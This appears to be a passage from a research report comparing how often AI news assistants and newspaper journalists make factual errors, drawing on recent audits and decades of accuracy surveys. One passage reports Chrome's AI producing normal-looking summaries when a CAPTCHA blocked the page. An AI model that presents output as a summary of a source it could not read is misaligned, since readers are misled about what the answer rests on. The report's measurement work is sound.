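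Counts of citations to state-controlled media call for the same caution. In NewsBench, 35% of answers to foreign policy prompts cited at least one such outlet, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Some of these citations are hard to defend. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited the same paper on the Uyghur genocide. But a count does not separate answers that rely on a state outlet from answers that warn about it. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT explained that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Readers need that context, but a citation count could still record the answer as a failure.

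### Why the rankings conflict

The Stanford test of February 2026 ranked Grok 4 second and GPT-5 last among the stronger models. NewsBench, three months later, ranked ChatGPT first and Grok last. The table shows both alongside ISD's results for English questions. All three rows give a failure rate, so lower is better.

| Audit | What counts as a failure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
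| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Wrong multiple-choice answer | 15% (GPT-5) | 4% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 10% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5% (Grok 4) |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | 9% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 11% (GPT-5.5) | 16% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 36% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 34% (Grok 4.3) |

The results differ partly because the companies had changed their models. The Stanford researchers tested GPT-5, while Forum AI names GPT-5.5 as the OpenAI model in one of its examples, so the two audits graded different products under the name ChatGPT. Forum AI gives no versions for the other three companies. Even repeating an audit with the same version could produce different results, because NewsGuard warns that results shift within weeks as new reporting appears online and depend on the user's location,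 language and subscription.

The length of the answers probably explains much of Grok's fall. A multiple-choice question tests a single fact, but a prose answer may contain a dozen, and NewsBench fails it if any one of them is wrong. Grok 4 got 5% of single facts wrong in the Stanford test. If each fact in a longer answer carried the same 5% risk independently, an 11-fact answer would contain an error 43% of the time, which matches Grok's rate in NewsBench. Forum AI's report does not give answer lengths, so it is unclear how much of the gap between ChatGPT and the others comes from ChatGPT making fewer claims.

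GPT-5 missed 15% of single facts in the Stanford test, but only 9% of ChatGPT's full answers in NewsBench contained an error. Answer length cannot explain the lower error rate, because longer answers have more chances to go wrong. Either the newer model was better, the questions were easier for it, or the judges missed some of its errors.

The audits asked different questions. Each Stanford question depended on a detail in one BBC article, and Stanford HAI notes that this favoured companies that do not respect the BBC's limits on crawling. This can explain only part of GPT-5's poor result, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also never cited the BBC and did better. NewsBench's questions ranged much more widely, and many of them, such as those about voter ID laws, do not depend on any particular outlet.

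The graders differed as well. The Stanford researchers scored most answers against a fixed key, which leaves little room for opinion, while NewsBench relied on AI judges that may have been stricter with some assistants than others. ISD's results are a useful check on NewsBench because its graders were people, and they also ranked OpenAI first and Google second, with Anthropic and xAI far behind. ISD penalised answers that left things out, whereas longer answers had more chances to fail in NewsBench. An assistant that did well in NewsBench only because its answers were short should have done badly with ISD, but GPT-5.5 came first in both.

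ChatGPT also did better than Claude in the October test by Innovating for the Public Good, making errors about a third as often. The evidence for ChatGPT's lead over Claude is therefore fairly strong for questions about politics and voting in mid-2026. It is much weaker for breaking news, because neither NewsBench nor ISD tested whether the newer models could find a story published that morning.

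## Surveys and records of error in human reporting

The main evidence on how often journalists get the news wrong comes from accuracy surveys, in which researchers send published articles to the people named in them and ask what is wrong. Since the 1930s, these surveys have found at least one error in roughly half of newspaper stories. Sources rate most of the errors as minor, and in one study reporters disputed more than three-quarters of the complaints.

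### From Charnley to Maier

Mitchell Charnley published the first survey of newspaper accuracy in 1936. According to Jonathan Stray's blog, Charnley mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them. He got 591 replies, and 46% of those stories contained an error. Colin Porlezza writes in his 2019 review, *Accuracy in Journalism*, that the most common complaint was about a story's meaning, followed by wrong names and titles. Many of the errors had already appeared in earlier articles.

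Six more American surveys between 1965 and 1999 found errors in 41% to 60% of stories. The lowest rate came from weekly papers in Oklahoma, which had more time to prepare their copy than dailies. In 1967 Fred Berry began separating factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, from subjective ones, where the facts are right but the story misleads by leaving something out or stressing the wrong point.

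The largest survey is *Accuracy Matters* (2005), by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon. He sent 4,800 local news and feature stories from 14 American newspapers to a main source in each, and 3,287 of the sources (68%) replied. They found an error of some kind in 61% of the stories. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 48.2% of these stories had a factual error and 46.5% had a subjective one. About a third of all the stories had both kinds, and 13% had only a subjective error.

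Maier counted an average of 1.36 errors per story across all stories, and just over two per story among those with errors. The factual error rate ranged from 42% at the best newspaper to 57% at the worst.

Some accounts of this research instead give a rate of 59% at 22 newspapers. That figure comes from the same project, but Maier's collaborator Philip Meyer classified the errors differently, so it does not independently confirm the 61%.

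### Switzerland and Italy

Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl tested the method in Europe in 2008. They took 1,000 stories from five regional newspapers in Switzerland and 1,000 from five in Italy, leaving out wire copy, and sent each story to a different source.

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories sent | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies | 3,287 | 504 | 154 |
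| Response rate | 68% | 50% | 15% |
| Stories with a factual error | 48.2% | 60% | 51.9% |
| Stories with a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The researchers call the Italian results exploratory because so few people answered. The gap between Swiss and American papers is too large to be due to chance, but it may reflect differences between the sources as much as between the newspapers. Swiss sources reported more factual errors but considered them less serious, and they trusted their papers slightly more than American sources did. The Swiss may have marked small errors that Americans let pass.

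The other explanation is editing. American papers have traditionally had at least two editors read a story before publication, while Swiss reporters tend to read each other's work. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Reviews sometimes list the Swiss 60% alongside Maier's 61%, as Porlezza does in his table of the main studies. But the Swiss figure covers only factual errors, while Maier's American figure includes subjective errors. The comparable American figure is 48%.

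### What sources complain about

Wrong dates, ages and addresses each appeared in about 3% of stories or fewer. Sources complained much more often about quotations, headlines and missing information. The table gives the share of stories with each fault.

| Complaint | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Quotation distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% |
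| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Number wrong | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Number misleading | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Sources did not consider the most frequent errors the most severe. Swiss sources rated a wrong name at 3.6 out of 7 for severity and a misquotation at 2.5. American sources judged a wrong address most severely, perhaps because readers had gone to the wrong place.

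Porlezza and colleagues also asked sources what had caused the errors. In both countries the most common answer, given for more than a quarter of flawed stories, was that the reporter had not understood the subject. Deadline pressure came second. Less than 2% blamed wrong information from the source.

That last figure is hard to believe. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 2002 German study of news agency stories based on press releases, which found that most of the factual errors were already in the releases. Accuracy surveys probably miss many such errors, because the person marking the story either believes the wrong fact or would rather not admit to having supplied it.

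### When reporters answer back

In *Newspaper Errors*, William Tillinghast (1982) asked reporters about the errors their sources alleged, which most researchers had not done. In the summer of 1980 he sent sources nearly all the bylined local stories from the San Jose Mercury and the San Jose News in California. Sources returned 270 of them (54%) and reported errors in 47% of those. He then put 200 of the complaints to the reporters, leaving out those about headlines, which reporters do not usually write.

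The reporters disputed 78% of the sources' complaints. They accepted 46% of the factual complaints but only 5% of the subjective ones, which concerned omissions, emphasis and misquotation. Tillinghast had moved misquotations into the subjective group after finding that most of those claims depended on judgement. There may be no fact that can settle a disagreement between a source and a reporter over what a story should have stressed.

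By the reporters' own account, at most 16% of the 270 stories in Tillinghast's study contained errors, fewer than the two in ten he reported. The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 complaints and accepted the other 44, so at most 44 stories were affected.

Reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints about their work, while younger ones accepted 14%. Unless complaints about the older reporters were more often justified, some younger reporters were refusing to admit real mistakes. The true rate of errors that sources noticed therefore probably lies between the sources' figure and the reporters' figure.

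The error rate also varied with length, as it does in the assistants' answers. Sources found errors in 40% of stories shorter than 10 column inches and 63% of those longer than 20.

### How far the surveys can be trusted

In most of these surveys, each story went to only one person, who knew some parts of it much better than others. A councillor will spot a wrong job title but may not know that the reporter misstated a tenant's rent. Sources also often complain about omissions, but mostly they can judge only what the story left out of their own account. If a reporter never called the other side, the source who did get a call may be happy with the article.

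Personal relations also matter. In a study of two West Coast newspapers, William Blankenburg found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew.

People who didn't reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. The factual error rate for all 4,800 American stories would be 33% if none of the 1,513 sources who didn't answer Maier would have reported a factual error, and 65% if all of them would have. The same calculation gives a range of 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 8% to 93% for Italy. The extremes are implausible, but the direction of the bias is unknown. Sources with a grievance may be more likely to reply, while the busiest officials, whom reporters quote most, may be less likely to.

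An alternative is to compare stories with official records. This removes the source's opinion, but much of what people tell reporters has no official record. A small Irish study from 2009 suggests that the surveys are not wildly inaccurate. The researchers checked 54 newspaper items and found at least one error in 29 of them, or 54%, with a margin of error of 13 points either way. They also surveyed sources at 14 newspapers, and only 3.4% of the 134 who replied rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious.

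About half of the stories in these surveys contained a factual error, according to someone involved in the story, and most of the errors were small. These results don't support the claim that half of newspaper stories are unreliable.

### How few errors newspapers correct

Counting published corrections would be far cheaper than mailing thousands of questionnaires. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier tested whether corrections are a usable measure of error at ten American dailies. According to the online magazine Slate, researchers sent each of 3,600 stories to a main source, and about 69% of the sources replied. They reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, slightly less than 2%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

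Maier accepted the sources' claims of error. The reporters in Tillinghast's study accepted 46% of factual complaints. If only that share of Maier's 1,220 stories contained a real error, the correction rate would be about 4%, which is still very low.

Only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about the errors. Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that many thought the error too trivial, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate. Newspapers corrected only four (3%) of the 130 stories whose sources had reported an error.

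In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman, who handles complaints from readers, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them dating from 2004. Yet most American editors and reporters told researchers that errors are always corrected once detected.

The number of corrections also changes for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and a newspaper that publishes none may not be looking for errors. National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008, and its corrections page then gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, after making it easier for readers to report mistakes by email and telephone. When the paper's public editor complained in 2007 that it had already corrected 269 misspelled names that year, Slate argued that the total more likely reflected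 rigour than negligence.

Complaints to regulators have a similar limit, because they leave out every error that nobody complained about. In *IPSO and accuracy*, Dagoula, Harrison and Katsirea compared how the Daily Mail, the Daily Telegraph, The Times and The Sun dealt with accuracy complaints in 2016 under IPSO, the British press regulator. Records like these are still useful for judging how a newspaper treats people who object.

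### What corrections contain

Corrections show which mistakes newspapers are willing to fix. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese financial newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Just over half concerned a wrong word, most often the name of a person, place or organisation. In 23 cases the writer had chosen the wrong Japanese character for the right sound, which is easy to do when typing phonetically. Errors in numbers made up 34% of the corrections, and 13% needed a whole phrase rewritten. The remaining four were grammatical.

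Some of the wrong numbers were far off. One article gave two tons instead of 20,000, and another reported a price per gallon as a price per barrel. Iwamoto and colleagues looked for such slips in 620 false answers from language models and found only one wrong character, magnitude or unit. The comparison is rough because other researchers had deliberately induced 375 of those answers, but it suggests that people and models make somewhat different kinds of errors.

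None of the 11 categories in the Nikkei study covers omissions, the most common complaint in the American and Swiss surveys. A newspaper can fix a misspelled name in one line, but it has more trouble publishing a correction that says it should have interviewed someone else, and corrections columns don't show how often stories have such gaps.

Even when errors are corrected, the corrections explain little. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University found that only 30% of the corrections specified when the error had happened and very few described how, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*.

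Numbers pose a further problem because journalists may not think to check them. Van Witsen (2020) interviewed 15 journalists for *How Daily Journalists Verify Numbers and Statistics in News Stories* and cites earlier research in which many journalists treated anything counted or measured as beyond argument. In Maier's 2005 survey, sources objected to misleading numbers almost as often as to wrong ones. A reporter who only checks a figure against the press release will not catch the misleading ones.

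### Quotations compared with recordings

Sources judge quotations from memory, so a recording is a better test. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared newspaper quotations with tapes of the speakers. According to Deseret News, she found that 40% of the quotations in national publications' coverage of the 1984 presidential debates were not word for word. Among Arizona newspaper reporters and the university's professional writers, only 10% of quotations were word for word.

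Most of the changes were trivial. One candidate's question, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?", became a statement that began "The real question is". Another speaker said "greenery" and the newspaper printed "landscaping". One writer changed "Spanish" to "Mexican", which is harder to excuse. Lehrer attributed the errors to memory, because people can remember a clause word for word only briefly and then remember only its meaning.

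Reporters covering a televised debate could check their quotations against a tape or transcript. The Arizona writers may have had only their notes, which might explain why they did so much worse.

Lehrer's figures also imply that sources don't report most of the changes. If nine out of ten quotations in local papers are inexact, nearly every story with a few quotations must contain an altered one, yet American sources reported a misquotation in only 21% of stories. They presumably didn't notice the other changes or didn't mind them. Error rates based on sources' complaints are far lower than those based on tapes because sources object to being misrepresented, not to every changed word that a tape would reveal.

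Journalists disagree on which standard applies. AJR, an American journalism magazine, asked whether readers take quotation marks as a promise of the exact words. Ed Cray, a journalism professor at the University of Southern California, thought they obviously did. Jon Franklin, who taught at the University of Oregon, replied that some do and some don't, and that journalists worry about it more than readers do.

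The courts have been more lenient than Cray. The psychologist Jeffrey Masson sued the New Yorker writer Janet Malcolm, accusing her of making up quotations from him, which she denied. A jury found that two of the five disputed quotations were false, but Malcolm won because she had not recklessly falsified one and the other was not defamatory.

A quotation can also mislead when every word is right. Journalists often cut their own questions, so a reply to a pointed question reads like something the speaker volunteered. Such a quotation would count as accurate under Lehrer's word-by-word test. In *Quoting Practices in Written Journalism*, Lauri Haapanen (2017) studied changes of this kind by comparing interview recordings with the published articles and then asking the journalists how they made their decisions.

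Recordings do not always prevent mistakes either. The New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd misquoted the wife of Bill de Blasio, then a candidate for mayor of New York, and blamed a coffee shop so noisy that her recorder had missed some of the words. *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, recounts the episode. The blog has collected many inexact quotations, and its post *Approximate quotations* (2012) separates careless quotations from invented ones, which these counts cannot do. It argues that most inexact quotations are innocent carelessness, but a profession that tolerates them finds it harder to police invented ones.

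### Online news since 2020

Nearly all these rates come from printed newspapers, most of them regional, and none of the surveys is later than 2009. Newsrooms have since lost many of their editors and now publish around the clock. In Swissinfo's *How a media industry under pressure does verification*, Porlezza said he was not aware of any recent follow-up to the Swiss survey.

The closest thing to a newer measurement covers a single story. In *Accuracy in Online Media*, Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John (2020) followed reports about a £13.49 whisky from the supermarket Lidl, which had won an award in 2019 for blended Scotch aged 12 years or less. They found 107 websites that carried the story, and 69% of the articles contained errors. They chose the story because misinformation about it had spread widely, so the 69% is not an error rate for online news in general.

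The study's findings on how errors spread are more useful. Most of the sites that got the story wrong had relied on other outlets instead of the original source, and how quickly they published mattered little. Newspapers have long copied errors. A 1977 study of two competing newspapers in Tucson found the same mistakes in both, and German research from the 1990s found that newspapers passed on errors in news agency copy without correcting them. The web makes copying easier. It could also make corrections easier, but only 17 of the 107 sites offered readers a way to request one.

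Opinion polls can't establish how often news reports are wrong. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news*, based on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults, found that just 10% said they rarely or never did. But people may call a report inaccurate because they disagree with it, and they may believe a false one, so the answers measure distrust as much as error.

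Stray proposed that news organisations measure their own accuracy by checking a random sample of their stories, perhaps two a day, by asking the sources or by having a reporter who had not worked on the story verify it. For a newsroom that publishes 1,000 stories a month, 60 checks would estimate the monthly error rate to within about 12 percentage points, and three months of checks would narrow that to about seven.

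## Comparing the error rates of assistants and journalists

In the BBC and EBU audit, 20% of the assistants' answers had a significant accuracy problem. In the accuracy surveys, sources found a factual error in about half of newspaper stories. The researchers counted different faults in different kinds of text, so the lower figure for assistants doesn't mean they are more accurate than journalists.

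| | BBC and EBU audit | Accuracy surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Journalists at the outlet named in the question | A person named in the story |
| What counts | Faults that could materially mislead | Any factual error, however small |
| Text | An answer of a few paragraphs | A full newspaper story |
| Subjects | 30 questions, many about world politics | Mostly local and regional news |
| Starting material | Pages that newsrooms had already published | Interviews, meetings and documents |
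| Date | 2025 | 1936 to 2009 |

Comparing only the more severe errors reverses the result. In the small Irish survey, only 3.4% of sources rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious. The assistants' rate of significant errors, 20%, is about six times as high. Neither ratio is very reliable, because what a source considers "serious" may not match what a broadcaster considers "significant".

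Assistants usually have better starting material than reporters. A reporter has to find out what happened, often from people who disagree or misremember. An assistant usually starts after a newsroom has done that work, so the journalists whose pages it used deserve some of the credit for a correct answer.

### The effect of length

A simple formula shows how much length matters. Suppose each claim has the same probability *q* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* claims are right is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the share of texts with at least one error is:

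item rate = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 20% of assistants' answers contain at least one error and each answer makes ten claims, about 2.2% of the claims are wrong. If 50% of newspaper articles contain at least one error and each article makes 30 claims, about 2.3% are wrong. The 30-point gap between answers and articles therefore nearly disappears when errors are counted per claim. Both lengths are assumptions, however, and other lengths could produce a gap. If the average article contained 60 claims, the journalists' rate would be 1.1% per claim, about half the assistants' rate.

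Forum AI's audit offers a way to test the formula. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the audit, used language models to split each answer into separate claims and check each one against the web. The last column of the table applies the formula to the paper's results.

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim | Formula's prediction |
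|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |

The prediction is too high for every model, probably because errors cluster. An answer that relies on one bad page may repeat several false claims from it. Newspaper errors cluster too. Maier's sources reported an average of 1.36 errors per story. If those errors fell at random, 74% of stories would have at least one, but only 61% did. Clustering also makes the formula underestimate *q* when used to calculate it from an item rate, so the true values are probably somewhat higher than 2.2% and 2.3%.

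GPT-5.5's answers contained more claims than Gemini's, so it did not come first by writing less. At the bottom of the ranking, Claude's claims were wrong more often than Grok's, but Grok gave slightly more faulty answers because its answers were longer.

A claim-level rate still depends on who decides what is false. When experts checked about 300 claims for Wilde and colleagues, their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about strictness. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council gives it a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". The AI judge tended to be stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found the rejection correct or arguable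 in 60% of them. Sources and reporters disagreed even more in Tillinghast's study, where reporters disputed 78% of the sources' complaints.

### Errors inherited from the article

An assistant that relays a newspaper article can repeat the article's mistakes and add its own. Let *h* be the share of articles that contain an error, *r* the chance that such an error reaches the answer, and *a* the share of answers in which the assistant makes an error of its own. An answer is free of error only if it inherits none, which has probability 1 − *hr*, and the assistant adds none, which has probability 1 − *a*. If the two are independent:

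error rate = 1 − (1 − *hr*)(1 − *a*)

With *h* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the combined rate is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. Nobody has measured *r*, but it should be well below 1, because a short answer leaves out most of an article's details, and many newspaper errors are in details such as job titles and the wording of quotations. The combined rate would be 24% if *r* were 0.1 and 60% if every error got through.

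The 32% combines errors of different severity, since *h* counts every factual error and *a* counts only significant ones. Using the Irish survey's 3.4% for *h* limits the calculation to serious errors and lowers the combined rate to just under 21%. On those figures, the assistant would have introduced nearly all the serious errors in its answers.

The formula also leaves out cases in which an assistant corrects an error in an article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes an article that gave a chapter title from Anthony Fauci's memoir as the title of the book. The AI summary gave the right title.

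An audit that only compares answers with their articles measures *a* alone, while one that checks the facts independently also counts inherited errors. Adding the articles' errors to the second audit's result would therefore count them twice. The BBC and EBU figure probably includes some inherited errors, because graders with expert knowledge would have recognised a few.

### AI-written and human-written newspaper articles

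The closest study to a direct comparison looks at newspaper articles, not assistants' answers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, flagged 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

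The researchers then checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one unsupported claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% and 2% to 11%, so chance cannot explain the gap.

Some of the mistakes resemble those in assistants' answers. One article reported that 52% of adult American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, when the share was 19%. The same article called Donald Trump the "former President" in 2025, much as ChatGPT had named a dead Pope as the current one. Another article, celebrating a newspaper's own history, gave its print schedule as five days a week instead of two.

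Pangram's labels don't prove who wrote an article, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. Labelling errors probably don't explain the result, though, because human-written articles put in the AI group by mistake would normally narrow the gap. The choice of newspapers is a more serious problem. Pangram flagged articles more than five times as often at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 as at larger ones, and small newspapers may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Russell and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups by newspaper or subject, hiding the labels from the checkers, or measuring how often two checkers agreed.

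The 5% error rate for human-written articles is also about a tenth of the rate that sources reported in American newspapers. Some of that difference may come from the choice of articles, but most of it probably comes from how they were checked. An outside checker can look up a statistic or a meeting transcript, but only the person interviewed is likely to know that a reporter misheard something on the phone. The check was therefore better at catching errors that contradict the public record, a kind of error that may be more typical of AI-written text.

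In one report on a county board meeting, the checkers found that most of the quotations did not match the transcript, though many were close to what people had said. Lehrer found that newspaper reporters also rarely quote word for word. If reporters alter quotations just as often in interviews that nobody transcribes, this kind of check will miss most of those changes. The 41% and 5% figures show that AI-written articles in American papers were less reliable in the summer of 2025, but the eight-to-one ratio may be exaggerated.

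An assistant with web search can also read current pages before it writes, an advantage that the program behind a newspaper article may not have had. Nobody outside the newsrooms knows which models produced the flagged articles, what material those models received or how much a reporter edited the output.

### Side-by-side tests of summaries

Summaries are closer to what assistants do with the news. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) describes a test led by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University. Her team gave four chatbots the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in three American communities, then compared the chatbots' summaries with ones people had written. They ran every prompt five times because chatbots' answers vary.

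ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Perplexity Pro wrote better 200-word summaries than the human writers did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The chatbots' short summaries contained more facts than the human ones and almost no made-up information. At about 500 words, the chatbots' summaries contained only about half of the facts in the human versions, and more made-up information than their short ones. The human writers took three or four hours on each summary, and the chatbots took about a minute.

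The result for long summaries is hard to interpret because the researchers judged them against a human-written version. Two reporters who condense the same three-hour meeting into 500 words will also choose different facts. Comparing two people's summaries would have shown how much overlap to expect. ChatGPT-4o's share of invented or wrong facts stayed below 1%, which is better evidence of accuracy.

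Results were less favourable for summaries of scientific papers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B distorted the findings by stating them too broadly in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

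The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when events are common, so this result is often misread as "nearly five times more likely". If 10% of the human summaries had overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the AI summaries had, or 3.5 times the human rate.

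The largest recent test covers news but includes no human summaries. In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues had the AI tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. The tools summarised a page that was already open, so they did not have to search for the article. On average across the 41,331 summaries, the article supported 83% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and left the rest unconfirmed.

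Which browser was most accurate depends on whether we count sentences or whole summaries. Edge had the highest share of accurate sentences, at 88%, compared with 83% for Comet and 77% for Chrome. But Comet had the highest share of summaries with no unsupported sentences, at 42%, compared with 25% for Edge and 12% for Chrome. Comet's summaries may have been shorter, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer of them.

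Many of the unsupported sentences were harmless. The researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found fault with 163. Nineteen of these added accurate background, such as that the Sensex and the Nifty are Indian share indexes, and another 19 used something else on the page, such as the title of a video. Nine sentences, 1% of the total, contained claims with no basis in the article. Each was in a different summary, so 10% of the summaries contained an invented claim.

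Xia and colleagues conclude that the summaries are "broadly accurate", and the low rate of contradictions supports this. But that rate does not show whether a browser summarises an article better or worse than an editor would. Many outlets publish their own summaries above their articles, and grading those the same way would have answered the question with little extra work.

### What a fair test would need

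A fair test would give people and assistants the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends the same instructions, response format and tools for both, and suggests using a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For news, the comparison group should depend on the question. Working journalists are the natural comparison for judging whether an assistant could do a newsroom's work. To judge whether someone is better off asking an assistant, the comparison should be with ordinary readers using a search engine.

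For a fair comparison, people and assistants must also be tested at the same time. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants on same-day BBC news and wanted people to answer the same questions, but found it too difficult to run both in real time. People who answered a week later would have had an extra week of coverage to draw on.

Researchers can control the starting material more easily. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system and a human author each write an article from the same dataset, and readers score the AI article against the human's published one. This removes the advantage assistants have when they start from finished journalism, but the scores measure article quality, not error rates.

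Judges comparing the work of assistants and journalists should not know who wrote what. When the press team at the journal *Science* tried AI summaries of research, it sent each one to the colleague who had written the human version, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. Writers who compare an AI summary with their own have an obvious reason to prefer their own, even if they were right in this case.

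OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, including reporters and editors. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. The ranking reflects the expert's preference, so a well-written article with a wrong date could still win. To compare error rates, judges would need to count the claims in each article, mark the false ones and rate them all on the same severity scale.

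An accuracy survey could do much of this. Researchers could send each source two short accounts of the same event, one by a journalist and one by an assistant, and ask what is wrong with each. The sample would have to be large. A study with separate groups would need about 900 texts in each to reliably detect a difference between error rates of 15% and 20%. That is a lot of work but possible, since Maier collected 3,287 replies.

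### Different kinds of mistake

Journalists and assistants both omit things, alter quotations and get numbers wrong, but often for different reasons. Reporters misquote people partly because they rely on notes and memory. An assistant that misquotes someone usually has the original wording but changes it, as Perplexity did with Sharon Graham's remarks about pay cuts. Sources most often blamed newspaper errors on reporters not understanding the subject, whereas the largest category in the Stanford test was assistants failing to find relevant pages.

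AI summaries appear particularly prone to merging what different people said. Of the 163 faulty sentences that Xia and colleagues examined, 51 had attribution errors, often because the summary combined two people's statements and credited both people with everything. One article reported that a rights advocate expected around 200 immigration agents to begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, while local officials expected only sweeps in several cities. The summary attributed the advocate's details to the officials too.

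Chrome also sometimes produced what looked like a normal summary when a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors, covered the page. This failure has no close equivalent in ordinary journalism, where a reporter who could not open a document would be expected to tell the editor. The published accuracy figures exclude 628 Chrome summaries collected from such pages, about 4% of the total. People who browse normally see fewer CAPTCHAs than an automated test does.

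Assistants may do better on sensationalism, which sources complained about in 18% of American stories. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers' summaries toned down the anger in 56% of articles that expressed any, and introduced it in only 2% of the others. They introduced fear more often, in 12% of articles that had none. This usually happened because the browsers condensed a long article with quotations from both sides into a few blunt sentences, dropping the words that had softened the criticism.

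### Errors without a public record

When a newspaper prints a mistake, every reader sees the same words, and anyone can look them up later. An assistant writes a new answer for each person who asks, so even when the same error reaches many people, each of them sees it privately.

Estimates of the total number of wrong answers are mostly guesswork. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times using 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time in October, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* multiplied the remaining 9% by Google's more than five trillion searches a year and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour.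 That calculation assumes that every search produces an AI summary and that everyday searches are as hard as the test questions. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, uses the same research but puts the figure at millions a day, which could be hundreds of times lower.

Readers often could not use the linked pages to check even correct answers. The Decoder reported that the pages did not confirm 56% of correct answers in February, up from 37% in October. Google said the study had "serious holes". The study also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

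The OECD database records all these errors as a single incident. Newspaper errors are easier to trace. Newspapers corrected only about 2% of the flawed stories in Maier's study, but the stories remain in the archive, where researchers can sample them. Someone misquoted by an assistant will usually never see the answer, and so cannot complain.

Outside researchers cannot sample the answers people actually received unless the company or its users share them. They have to ask their own questions, so the published error rates depend heavily on which questions they choose. A company could keep a random sample of real answers, remove personal details, and let outsiders check them, much as Stray proposed that newsrooms check their own stories.

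## How newsrooms verify before they publish, and what the checks catch

Stray's random samples would show a newsroom how often its published stories are wrong. Newsrooms also check their copy before publishing it, and these are the checks an AI company could try to imitate.

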